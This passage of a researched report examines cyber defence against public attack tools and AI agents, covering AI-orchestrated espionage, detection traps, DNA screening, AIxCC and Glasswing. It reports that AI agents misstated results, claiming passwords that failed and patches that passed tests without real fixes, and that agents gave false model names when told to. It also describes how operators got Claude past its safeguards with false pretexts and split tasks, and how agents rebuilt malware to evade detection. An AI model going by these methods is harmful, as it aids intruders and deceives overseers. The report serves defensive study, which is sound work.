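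Several other changes could have had the same effect. Ransomware gangs announce themselves with a ransom note, so a larger share of ransomware cases lowers the median dwell time even if detection does not improve. The mix of cases can also raise the median. Help Net Security attributes the rise in 2025 mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities, each with a median dwell time of 122 days. Organisations also bought products that record activity on every computer and hired more people to read the alerts.

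Public tools may have contributed to some of these changes. A vendor's repair counts as absorption if a public tool prompted it, as Mimikatz probably did for Windows's stored passwords, but not if the vendor would have made the repair anyway. Similarly, security staff may have trained on Metasploit, but an employer could also have trained them in other ways. The explanations predict different patterns:

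| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Rules based on public tools | Detection improves soon after a rule comes out, mainly for attacks with that tool and at organisations that deploy the rule |
| Vendor repairs and patching | Attacks fail on repaired machines, whether or not anyone deploys a rule, and still succeed on the others |
| Market pressure | Products improve where customers compare them or bad publicity threatens sales, even without a new public tool |
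| A larger skilled workforce | Detection improves for private as well as public tools, mainly at organisations that hire |

There is some evidence for each row, but most of it comes from single cases. In a side-by-side test at one SOC, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues found that better rules greatly reduced needless alerts, but the test did not show that the rules stopped more break-ins. Changes in Windows show that repairs can work without rules. The move to encrypted websites after Firesheep is a plausible case of public pressure. Mitra and Ransbotham also write in their blog post that without such pressure, private reporting may hide how urgent a repair is. If so, publishing a tool could help by embarrassing a vendor, even if nobody wrote a rule from it.

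The decline of Cobalt Strike shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Attackers used it less after Google published detection signatures in 2022, as one would expect if the signatures had worked. But in June 2024 police forces and companies also took down nearly 600 servers running unlicensed copies, and attackers had other tools to move to. A researcher could isolate the effect of the signatures by checking whether attackers abandoned the covered versions sooner than they abandoned the newest version, which Google had left out.

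Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated evidence of a patch for only 590 of 3,758 exploited flaws, most of it from Red Hat and Microsoft. Without the date of the patch, nobody can tell whether attacks on a flaw stopped because organisations had patched it or because they had begun to detect it.

Snort would allow a better test. Its owner, Cisco, gives new official rules to paying subscribers at once and to other registered users 30 days later. Researchers could compare how often intruders succeed against each group during those 30 days, both for attacks that a new rule covers and for attacks that it doesn't. Subscribers probably have more money and staff, but that should help them against both kinds of attack. If their advantage were larger for the attacks that the rule covers and shrank after 30 days, the rule would be the likely reason.

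### Delayed release

Researchers can give defenders a head start without keeping a tool private forever. In June 2021, Will Schroeder, one of Empire's developers, and Lee Christensen of the security company SpecterOps published a paper on Active Directory Certificate Services. This part of Windows issues digital certificates that people and computers use to prove who they are. Schroeder and Christensen showed that if the service was carelessly configured, an ordinary employee could obtain a certificate in an administrator's name and log in with it.

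The paper explained how to prevent and detect these attacks, and SpecterOps released a free program that looked for the dangerous settings. Schroeder and Christensen held back their attack tools, Certify and ForgeCert, until the Black Hat conference in August, about seven weeks later.

A head start like this raises *q*. With the other values in the example unchanged, each increase of 0.1 in *q* raises the limit on added attacks by about two percentage points. For half of the flaws in Shoaib and colleagues' comparison, delaying the exploit's release by 22 days would have meant the rule came out no later than the exploit. But this assumes somebody could have written the rule without the public exploit. If engineers need the exploit, delaying its release delays the rule too. SpecterOps avoided this problem by publishing the detection advice before the tools, which goes further than Bejtlich's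 request that researchers publish both together.

Delaying a tool's release gives less protection if others can reproduce the work. The SpecterOps paper described the attacks in enough detail for a skilled reader to start writing a tool at once. Delay also helps little when intruders are already exploiting a flaw, because they don't need the researcher's version.

Some organisations still hadn't fixed the problem after seven weeks, or even after four years. Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers were still using badly configured certificate templates to create administrator accounts. Each organisation has to find and change these settings itself, because they aren't a flaw that a Microsoft update can remove. Delay gives prepared defenders time to act, but it doesn't help organisations that never check their settings.

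### Fussell on AI and private research

Patrick Fussell of IBM argues that AI is removing a delay that used to help defenders. Six years ago, an inexperienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab, try it out and work out why it failed. Defenders could use that time to write detection rules and make fixes. Now an LLM trained on public research can do much of that work for the attacker. In the terms of the model, attacks come earlier, which lowers *q*, and more people can carry them out, which raises *g*.

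The timing data support this only in part. The median delay in Garrity's data fell from 120 to 80 days, but about 200 flaws had their first known attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in his 2024 and 2025 comparison groups. If AI were helping beginners use new exploits sooner, that number should be among the first to rise. Kutscher also says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. These figures end in June 2026 at the latest, so they can't show the effect of the stronger models released since.

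Fussell expects experts to respond by publishing less. He already sees speakers who describe a technique without releasing all the code, tools that go only to known testers in closed trials, and vendors that vet their customers carefully. He admits that newcomers will find it harder to learn, and that companies whose detection rules depend on public research will have to focus more on private partnerships. In return, he expects useful techniques to keep working for longer and professionals to regain their lead over less committed attackers. Defenders in trusted groups would also receive earlier and more detailed information than public sources provide.

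A penetration tester benefits when a technique keeps working, but it keeps working because few defenders can detect or prevent it. A hospital outside the trusted groups loses little as long as intruders don't have the technique. If intruders discover or steal it, the hospital's engineer has no public exploit from which to write a detection rule.

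## Detecting attacks made with AI models

A working exploit contains the details the hospital's engineer needs to write a detection rule. Shoaib and colleagues also found that exploits written by different people for the same flaw send requests to the same addresses, which helps explain why a rule based on one exploit can catch another.

The weights of an AI model are much less helpful. They are billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any text, and nobody can tell from them which attacks the model can produce, so the engineer has to run the model and examine its output. If she asks it for a password stealer a hundred times, she may get a hundred different programs, and an intruder may later get yet another. She can look for features the samples share, but she can't be sure the next one will have them.

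This matters less when the target tightly constrains the attack. An exploit for the booking flaw has to send an overlong name to `/booking` whether a person or a model wrote it, so the 500-character rule catches both. The rule doesn't help if a model finds an unpublished flaw. Once inside the network, a model can also write its own tools, which the target constrains less.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing AI research

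Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing publication norms from computer security. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the software term for telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. People who favoured release also borrowed arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack.

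Shevlane and Dafoe think such arguments often hold for software because software is easy to repair. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Locks are harder to repair. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was for each building to replace its master-key system.

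Some researchers argue that AI misuse, like a flaw in a physical lock, is often hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can change.

Detecting AI output helps only partly. When Grover's makers discarded every fake article their detector caught, it did worse on the rest until they retrained it on many of those articles. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. To catch an AI-generated impersonation of an executive, a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and tolerate false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security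 research does.

Break-ins by AI models fall between the two. The hospital can patch the flaw that a model exploits, but copies of the model that people have already downloaded can still find other flaws, and no update can remove that ability.

### The replies

One reply is that critics of open models have to show what these models add to the means attackers already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assesses a 2023 paper on the risks of releasing models. It finds that the paper gives no evidence that open models had contributed to security incidents by helping people write malware, and does not compare open models with what attackers could find online or get from closed models. Shevlane and Dafoe had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that some states could build a model themselves, but think the assessment should cover all potential attackers, most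 of whom could not.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this disagreement into a model. If a developer withholds an AI model, each group obtains an equally good substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year, by training one, stealing one or waiting for a competitor's release. After *t* years, the group has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−*λt*). Immediate release therefore raises the capability it can expect to have at that point by

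*q* × e^(−*λt*)

where *q* is the model's usefulness to that group. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.39*q* for the attackers after one year and 0.50*q* for the defenders. Withholding it would have delayed the defenders more.

But release adds nearly all of *q* for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. The rates are also assumed rather than measured. Commey says that a delay for defenders doesn't by itself justify release, since the harm from more beginners might outweigh it.

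In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues for giving as many defenders as possible access to the most capable models. He thinks the hard part is getting reliable defensive work from a model, and expects security engineers, hobbyists and graduate students to solve it, much as earlier academics did the groundwork on fuzzing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that open weights let more people find a model's flaws, but adds that a developer generally can't reverse a release and can't make anyone adopt a corrected version.

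*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) proposes a compromise modelled on responsible disclosure, in which defenders get a new model some time before everyone else. Commey points out that this gives a defender an exclusive head start only if she puts the model to use before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. With Commey's assumptions, the chance of this is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

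where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy the model, *λ* is the attackers' rate and *τ* is the length of the head start. Suppose defenders take six months on average, so that *μ* is 2, and the head start also lasts six months. At the baseline rate for attackers, the chance is about 52%. Hospitals that take two years to deploy anything would do much worse.

### An AI agent with ordinary tools

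Existing detection rules are most likely to work against an AI agent that uses tools defenders already know. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

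The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as launching an exploit or taking data out. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the rest alone.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools: network scanners, database exploitation frameworks, password crackers and programs for analysing software. The code it wrote itself mostly connected these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to operate other programs.

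A rule that recognises a scanner's traffic should raise an alert whether a person or an agent started the scan. The earlier model's *p*, the share of attacks that use public tools, may stay high even if agents carry out most attacks. However, Anthropic doesn't name the tools or say whether the victims' own detection systems raised alerts. Any alerts at the organisations that GTG-1002 broke into didn't keep it out.

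MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK under techniques that human intruders also use, such as searching a network for services. ATT&CK can therefore describe the attack, but this does not show that security products would detect it.

In one attack, Claude found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, and wrote its own payload for it instead of using a ready-made one. The work up to and just after the break-in took Claude between one and four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing it. A rule for the scanner might have caught the preparation, but no rule based on a published exploit would have included that payload.

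Some of Claude's behavior could have helped the defenders. At its busiest, it made several requests per second, faster than any person could type, though ordinary scanners do this too. It also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An agent that tries such passwords on many machines produces failed logins, which are easy to record and count.

Anthropic discovered the campaign through the group's use of Claude and banned the accounts over the next ten days. This kind of detection requires a company that runs the model and can see how customers use it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, only the victims could have noticed.

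### Malware that an agent rebuilds

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a harder case. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation aimed mainly at Ukraine and its supporters, used its own malware for Windows and phones. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware. When a product detected a program, the agents changed and rebuilt that program until it evaded detection, then put the new version on the servers from which victims would download it.

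Vigna and colleagues automated something similar in 2004, but their tool chose from changes people had written in advance, whereas an AI model can rewrite the whole attack program. Anthropic says attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders write them, which would reverse the old pattern in which each new signature slowed the attacker down. It gives no figures on how long a rebuild took or how often it worked. The malware also stopped security updates on infected machines, so those machines would not have received a new signature anyway.

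Rules that match an intruder's actions should stay useful longer than rules that match a file. GTG-20006 registered its own devices in victims' cloud accounts, copied whole mailboxes and redirected hotel guests' internet traffic. Even if it rebuilt its malware every day, registering a device would still leave a record in the account's logs. But employees also register new devices, so an analyst has to work out which ones belong to the intruder.

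Anthropic adds that public frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build for itself. Like earlier public attack tools, these frameworks consist of code that defenders can also download.

### Recognising an agent

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and feeds the results back to it. Researchers have tried to recognise both from the traces they leave.

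Defenders first need to tell AI agents from other attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr (2024) set up deliberately vulnerable servers that contained hidden instructions for AI models. A program that obeyed such an instruction at the speed of a language model was probably an agent. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, of which eight may have come from AI agents. Since then, agents have become far more common among attackers, and leading models have become better at ignoring hidden instructions.

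Ordinary websites can also collect evidence. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes web agents by the timing of their traffic, how they set up encrypted connections and their behaviour in the browser. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies which of 14 models drives an agent from its actions on the page alone, with an F1 score of up to 0.96. But a classifier trained on agents with one harness failed on agents with another, so defenders would need samples from each. The study also assumes that the website knows its visitor is an agent, and tests harmless browsing instead of attacks.

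*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services built to study attackers. They give an agent something useful, such as passwords, only after it has done something revealing. One is an MCP server that supposedly holds the keys to a set of electrical substations. The agent must name its model before it can connect, then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback plan. Real services sometimes require such things, so these requests do little to give away the trap.

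In 32% of runs, agents gave at least one false model name, usually that of an old model. Pasquini and colleagues therefore listed the usual false names and accepted the first plausible name that wasn't on the list. That name was correct in 89% of runs across three traps.

When that failed, they looked at the agent's writing. Their classifier splits the text into fragments of two to five characters, gives more weight to rare ones, and finds the known model whose average text is most similar. On the MCP server, this method alone picked the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 36% when the classifier had seen no examples of the agent's task.

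The harness was easier to identify. Pasquini and colleagues read the source code of about twenty harnesses and designed a trap around their differences. For example, Hermes Agent shortens anything that looks like a secret key before showing it to the model, so an agent that tries to log in with the shortened key must be using a harness that does this. The trap also delays one answer for 150 seconds, because each harness stops waiting, or lets the model carry on, after a different time. Rules based on these differences correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs, without training on previous attacks.

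The researchers could study the harness through its code, much as the hospital's engineer studied the exploit. To learn how the models behaved, they had to launch attacks and collect samples.

Some traces also survive an attempt to hide them. Pasquini and colleagues told agents running on six models to give a particular false name whenever anything asked what they were, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. With this instruction, the share of models identified by the method based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of the method based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The instruction covered only the name, so an attacker could also tell the agent to imitate another model's style.

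Attackers can also change a harness's time limits and read the study. Pasquini and colleagues expect any deception to lose its value as people learn about it, so they automated the design of new traps. They mention another study in which an agent recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time with a list of clues and 19% of the time without it.

Knowing which model and harness an attacker used doesn't stop the attack, but it could help investigators link break-ins at different organisations. The link would be weak, because thousands of unrelated people use the same models and harnesses.

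### Moving the attacker to a copy

A defence that can recognise a visitor before the exploit arrives doesn't have to recognise the exploit. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a defence against ARTEX, a public framework for attacks made with AI. Its developer released it in July 2026, and by late August criminals and spies were using it.

Before an attack, two AI agents read the website's code and plan where to put fake pages and fake passwords that no ordinary visitor should touch. Planning takes 7 to 16 minutes and costs about two dollars per application. During the attack, a simple program monitors each visitor. It marks a visitor as a confirmed attacker if they use a fake password, open a fake page or send a suspicious request to a part of the site that the agents flagged as possibly vulnerable. From then on, that visitor can reach only a separate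 copy of the website with invented secrets.

Roh and colleagues tested this defence on 40 known web flaws, then on 20 others they had not used to design it. The attacker didn't know which flaw it was looking for. The table shows how many real websites the attacker compromised.

| Attacker and tasks | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 flaws | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 flaws | 20 | 0 |
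| ARTEX, 20 new flaws | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX's exploit still worked in about half of the defended runs, but only on the copy. The defence therefore didn't depend on blocking the exploit or on anyone having seen it before. ARTEX also reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks.

Nine of the 40 ARTEX runs with the defence were invalid. There were no compromises on the 30 tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without the defence and had a valid run with it. With only 30 attempts, the true rate of compromise could still be as high as 11.6%. The main danger is that a request reaches the real website before the program has confirmed that the sender is an attacker.

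The test also made the attacker easy to identify, because every request from the attacker came through a separate channel. A hospital would have to rely on network addresses or login sessions. An attacker who changed address would be treated as a new, unknown visitor, and patients who shared an address with an attacker might be sent to the copy and make their appointments there.

### Detectors trained on samples

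Defenders who can't read an attack's essential details from code often train a classifier on examples instead. They did this for ordinary attack tools long before AI agents existed, and the results show how badly such classifiers can generalise.

CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular training sets for intrusion detection, consists of five days of network traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded in July 2017. The attackers used public tools, including Nmap, Metasploit and several programs that overload websites. Researchers reduce the traffic to about 80 measurements per connection, such as duration and average packet size, and train a classifier to separate attacks from harmless use.

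Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained four kinds of classifier on CIC-IDS2017, a similar dataset from 2018 and corrected versions of both. The classifiers were almost perfect on the dataset they were trained on, but most did about as well as guessing on another, even though the two datasets contain many of the same types of attack. The classifiers had apparently learned features of one test network, or errors in its data, instead of features essential to the attacks.

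Deepfake detectors have a similar problem with new image and video generators. The benchmark *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. It scores them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Detectors retrained on some of the new material did better, but still not as well as human forensic analysts.

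Retraining helped Grover's detector too. Defenders can therefore train a detector to recognize a generator's output if they have enough samples of it, but they have to retrain it for each new generator, and it is weakest just after a new one comes out.

### A patch for DNA screening

Defenders have also used open AI tools to find and repair a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence. Open AI tools for protein design can propose a protein whose shape is similar to that of a dangerous one but whose sequence is quite different, and a screening program might not recognise it.

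*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) tested four biosecurity screening programs. The Microsoft-led team used AI protein design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through the programs. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Results varied widely between programs, and the weakest flagged only about a quarter of the variants.

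The team treated the weakness like a serious software flaw, privately telling the developers of the screening programs and working with them on patches before publishing. After the patches, the programs flagged on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work like the original. The team also let an independent organisation decide who can access its data and some of its code.

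Three things made this easier than detecting malware. A variant is dangerous only if it still works, which limits how much a designer can change it, much as the booking flaw limits changes to an exploit. A few developers could update programs that many DNA companies use, so those companies didn't have to do anything. The researchers could also generate tens of thousands of samples without waiting for a real attack.

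But the 97% figure depends on predictions of which variants would work, and nobody tested those predictions in a laboratory for this study. A newer design tool may also produce variants that the patched programs miss. The patches help only when a company screens its orders, and not all companies do.

### Rules for attacks on chatbots

Organisations also have to detect attacks on their own AI applications. The hospital might have a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and an attacker might try to get it to ignore its instructions or reveal someone's records. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) presents a program that turns successful test attacks on such applications into Sigma rules.

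The program has a fixed set of test attacks, or probes, each with a permanent number and a category, such as prompt injection. When a probe succeeds, the program creates a rule from the template for that category, drawn from a library of 23. The rule links back to the probe, so an analyst who receives an alert can see why the rule exists. The same finding always produces the same rule, which isn't true when AI models write the rules.

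Every successful probe produced a rule because Maiorano had written a template for every category in the collection. Each rule describes the probe's category rather than the particular probe, so its quality depends on the template.

Maiorano then tested the prompt-injection rules on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests to chatbots. The first version caught none of 50 requests because it matched well-known phrases used to trick chatbots, while the AdvBench requests are written in plain language. After seeing this result, Maiorano added words such as "phishing" and "malware" and patterns that match a verb followed by something harmful. The new rules caught 30 of the 50 in a simulation but only 15 in a working SIEM system, because that system interprets patterns differently.

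AdvBench was no longer a fair test by then, because Maiorano had changed the templates in response to it. HarmBench, another public collection, is a fairer test, and the rules caught 7 of 50 requests from it. They also flagged 2 of 26 harmless requests (7.7%). At that rate, they would produce about 770 false alerts a day for a chatbot that receives 10,000 messages daily. The real number would probably be lower, because some of the harmless test messages were deliberately tricky, such as a request to explain phishing for staff training.

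Maiorano offers the rules only as a starting point for analysts. None of these tests included attackers who knew the rules and tried to avoid them. Defences that do well against published attacks usually do much worse when attackers adapt to those defences.

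## AI models as tools for testing defences

Penetration testers are expensive, and many organisations hire one only once a year. An AI agent can do part of the work whenever the organisation chooses. It scans a system, guesses where a weakness might be, runs a tool to test the guess and reads the result. If the test succeeds, the agent has confirmed a flaw and can propose a patch. The hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for most of these steps in its attacks.

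### Metasploit's interface for agents

Metasploit 6.5, a public attack tool, includes an MCP server that gives AI agents a standard way to use it through 16 functions. Twelve only read information, such as the list of exploits, the results of earlier scans, stored passwords and the output of open sessions. The other four run an exploit, run its check, send commands to a compromised machine or close a session. Rapid7 disables these four by default, and the operator can enable them in the settings.

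Rapid7 gives an example of how an agent might work through a test:

| Step | Functions | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Find targets and exploits that fit them | `msf_host_info`, `msf_service_info`, `msf_search_modules` | Yes |
| Check whether the target is vulnerable | `msf_module_check` | No |
| Launch the exploit | `msf_module_execute` | No |
| Confirm the session and read its output | `msf_session_list`, `msf_session_read` | Yes |
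| Send further commands | `msf_session_write` | No |

With the default settings, an agent at the hospital could notice that an earlier scan had recorded WordPress 7.0.1, a version that one of the August modules attacks. It could find out whether the attack works on the hospital's site only if somebody enabled the other functions.

Rapid7 describes this arrangement as a "human-in-the-loop" gate for all offensive actions. A person decides whether to enable the four functions, but in Rapid7's example the agent then runs the check and the exploit without asking again. A hospital that wants to approve each attack has to set up that approval in the program that runs the agent. The hospital also has to make sure the agent attacks only the machines it has agreed to test.

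The default settings protect careful users from accidents, but a criminal can change them. The read-only functions also carry a risk, because if the hospital uses a model on another company's servers, any stored passwords that the agent looks up go to that company.

Rapid7's example ends with an open session. The hospital's administrators still have to upgrade WordPress, and the agent can repeat the attack afterwards to test the upgrade. This makes frequent retests easy, but they cover only flaws for which someone has already written a module. To find a new flaw and write a patch, an agent usually works from the program's source code.

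### How Mozilla confirms a flaw

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a harness that Mozilla built on top of its existing fuzzing system to find bugs in the Firefox browser. The harness gives each agent one source file and tells it to find a bug there and build a test case, an input that should make Firefox misbehave. It then runs the test case so the agent can see whether its guess was right.

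One of the bugs, which fuzzers had missed for years, was in how Firefox handled tables on web pages. A cell with the setting `rowspan=0` extends to the last row of its section of the table. Firefox stored the number of rows a cell spans in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers up to 65,535, and normally capped anything larger. Zero bypassed the cap, so a table with more rows than that overflowed the field.

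The method is practical because the agent has to produce a working test case, which lets it discard most of its wrong guesses before an engineer sees them. Mozilla had previously asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws by reading code, but they raised too many false alarms.

In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

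This is some of the best evidence that frontier models help defenders, because the software's maintainers confirmed and fixed the bugs. But a high severity rating doesn't mean an intruder could have taken over a computer. Mozilla rates bugs mainly by the kind of crash they cause and usually doesn't build an exploit. An attacker would normally need to combine several bugs to get past Firefox's other defences.

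Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 as it had for version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla says it also greatly improved its harness over the same few months, so the increase isn't due to the model alone.

The agents tested Firefox's defences as well as its code. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges. Researchers had sometimes escaped from it by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla's engineers saw in the harness's logs that the agents had tried to escape this way many times and failed.

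### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 to test whether AI systems could find and patch flaws without human help. In August 2024, 42 teams competed in the semifinal, and the best seven went on to the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records.

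The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others covered only a recent change to one. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and nobody was allowed to intervene. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models.

A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. It could also earn one point for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct, and up to seven for grouping its findings on the same flaw. Slow answers earned as little as half the points. The organisers tested each patch against the inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

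According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a triggering input, a patch, an assessment of a warning or a group of findings as a success, so $152 is not the average cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure overstates the cost for a single system because the teams repeated much of each other's work. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems or having a person review the patches.

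Reliability mattered as much as sophistication. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. A system that had dependably applied basic techniques throughout the final would have placed in the top three. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin partly because its system kept working after its closest competitors' systems had stopped. But the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, many of which required input in a complicated format to trigger.

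AI agents were weaker at writing patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed automatic tests, and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. One patch stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, the agents often limited the number of repetitions without correcting the error that caused the loop.

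Both agents used a model from February 2025, so newer models may do better. The finalists' systems also submitted some wrong patches, though mostly at lower rates. If no test included a patient with a long name, a patch for the hospital's booking flaw could similarly pass every test by refusing names longer than 20 characters, so someone who knows the program has to read the patch.

### The systems after the contest

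The teams have released their systems as open source. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used them on important software. When this phase ended in March 2026, it had awarded $830,000 of that money, and the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The final also turned up real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of which the systems had patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that specialists reproduced 27 by hand before anyone contacted the maintainers. Not all of these needed a security fix. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI warn users to expect errors when the program processes documents, so they don't treat these errors as security flaws.

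One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers have fixed nine of those flaws.

Organisations that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the systems. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five such organisations. Some did not understand how the technology would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success working with the US health department on medical devices. It had to build a new system for this, because the software inside such devices often comes without source code.

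Cost is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues note that the systems ran on large cloud installations with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while a volunteer maintainer needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. The systems' code is open source, but the teams relied mainly on commercial models, and only one finalist used an open-source model that it had trained further. Someone who downloads such a system still has to pay for a model and follow its provider's rules.

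### The queue for repairs

Finding a flaw with an AI agent makes software safer only once someone has confirmed the flaw, written a patch and installed it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, has built up a backlog of this work. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and also used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

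By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security specialists had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

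Later figures show that the queue kept growing. The first column comes from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard that Openwall (2026) posted in May, and the second from Anthropic's (2026) November update of the dashboard. Both columns cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
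| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 patches, or about one patch for every 6.6 reports. If reports had stopped in November and maintainers had continued at the same pace, they would have needed almost four years to clear the queue. This estimate is probably too high, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports will turn out to be wrong.

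In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's figures with its published list of individual findings, about five months into the Glasswing project. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, but the list contained only 202. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 findings. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

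Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the findings it checks are real, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. But it had withdrawn only 9% of the findings on the list, and more than three-quarters were still waiting for a fix, so the claim could turn out to be right or wrong. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also found the small number of patches odd and criticised the company for withholding details.

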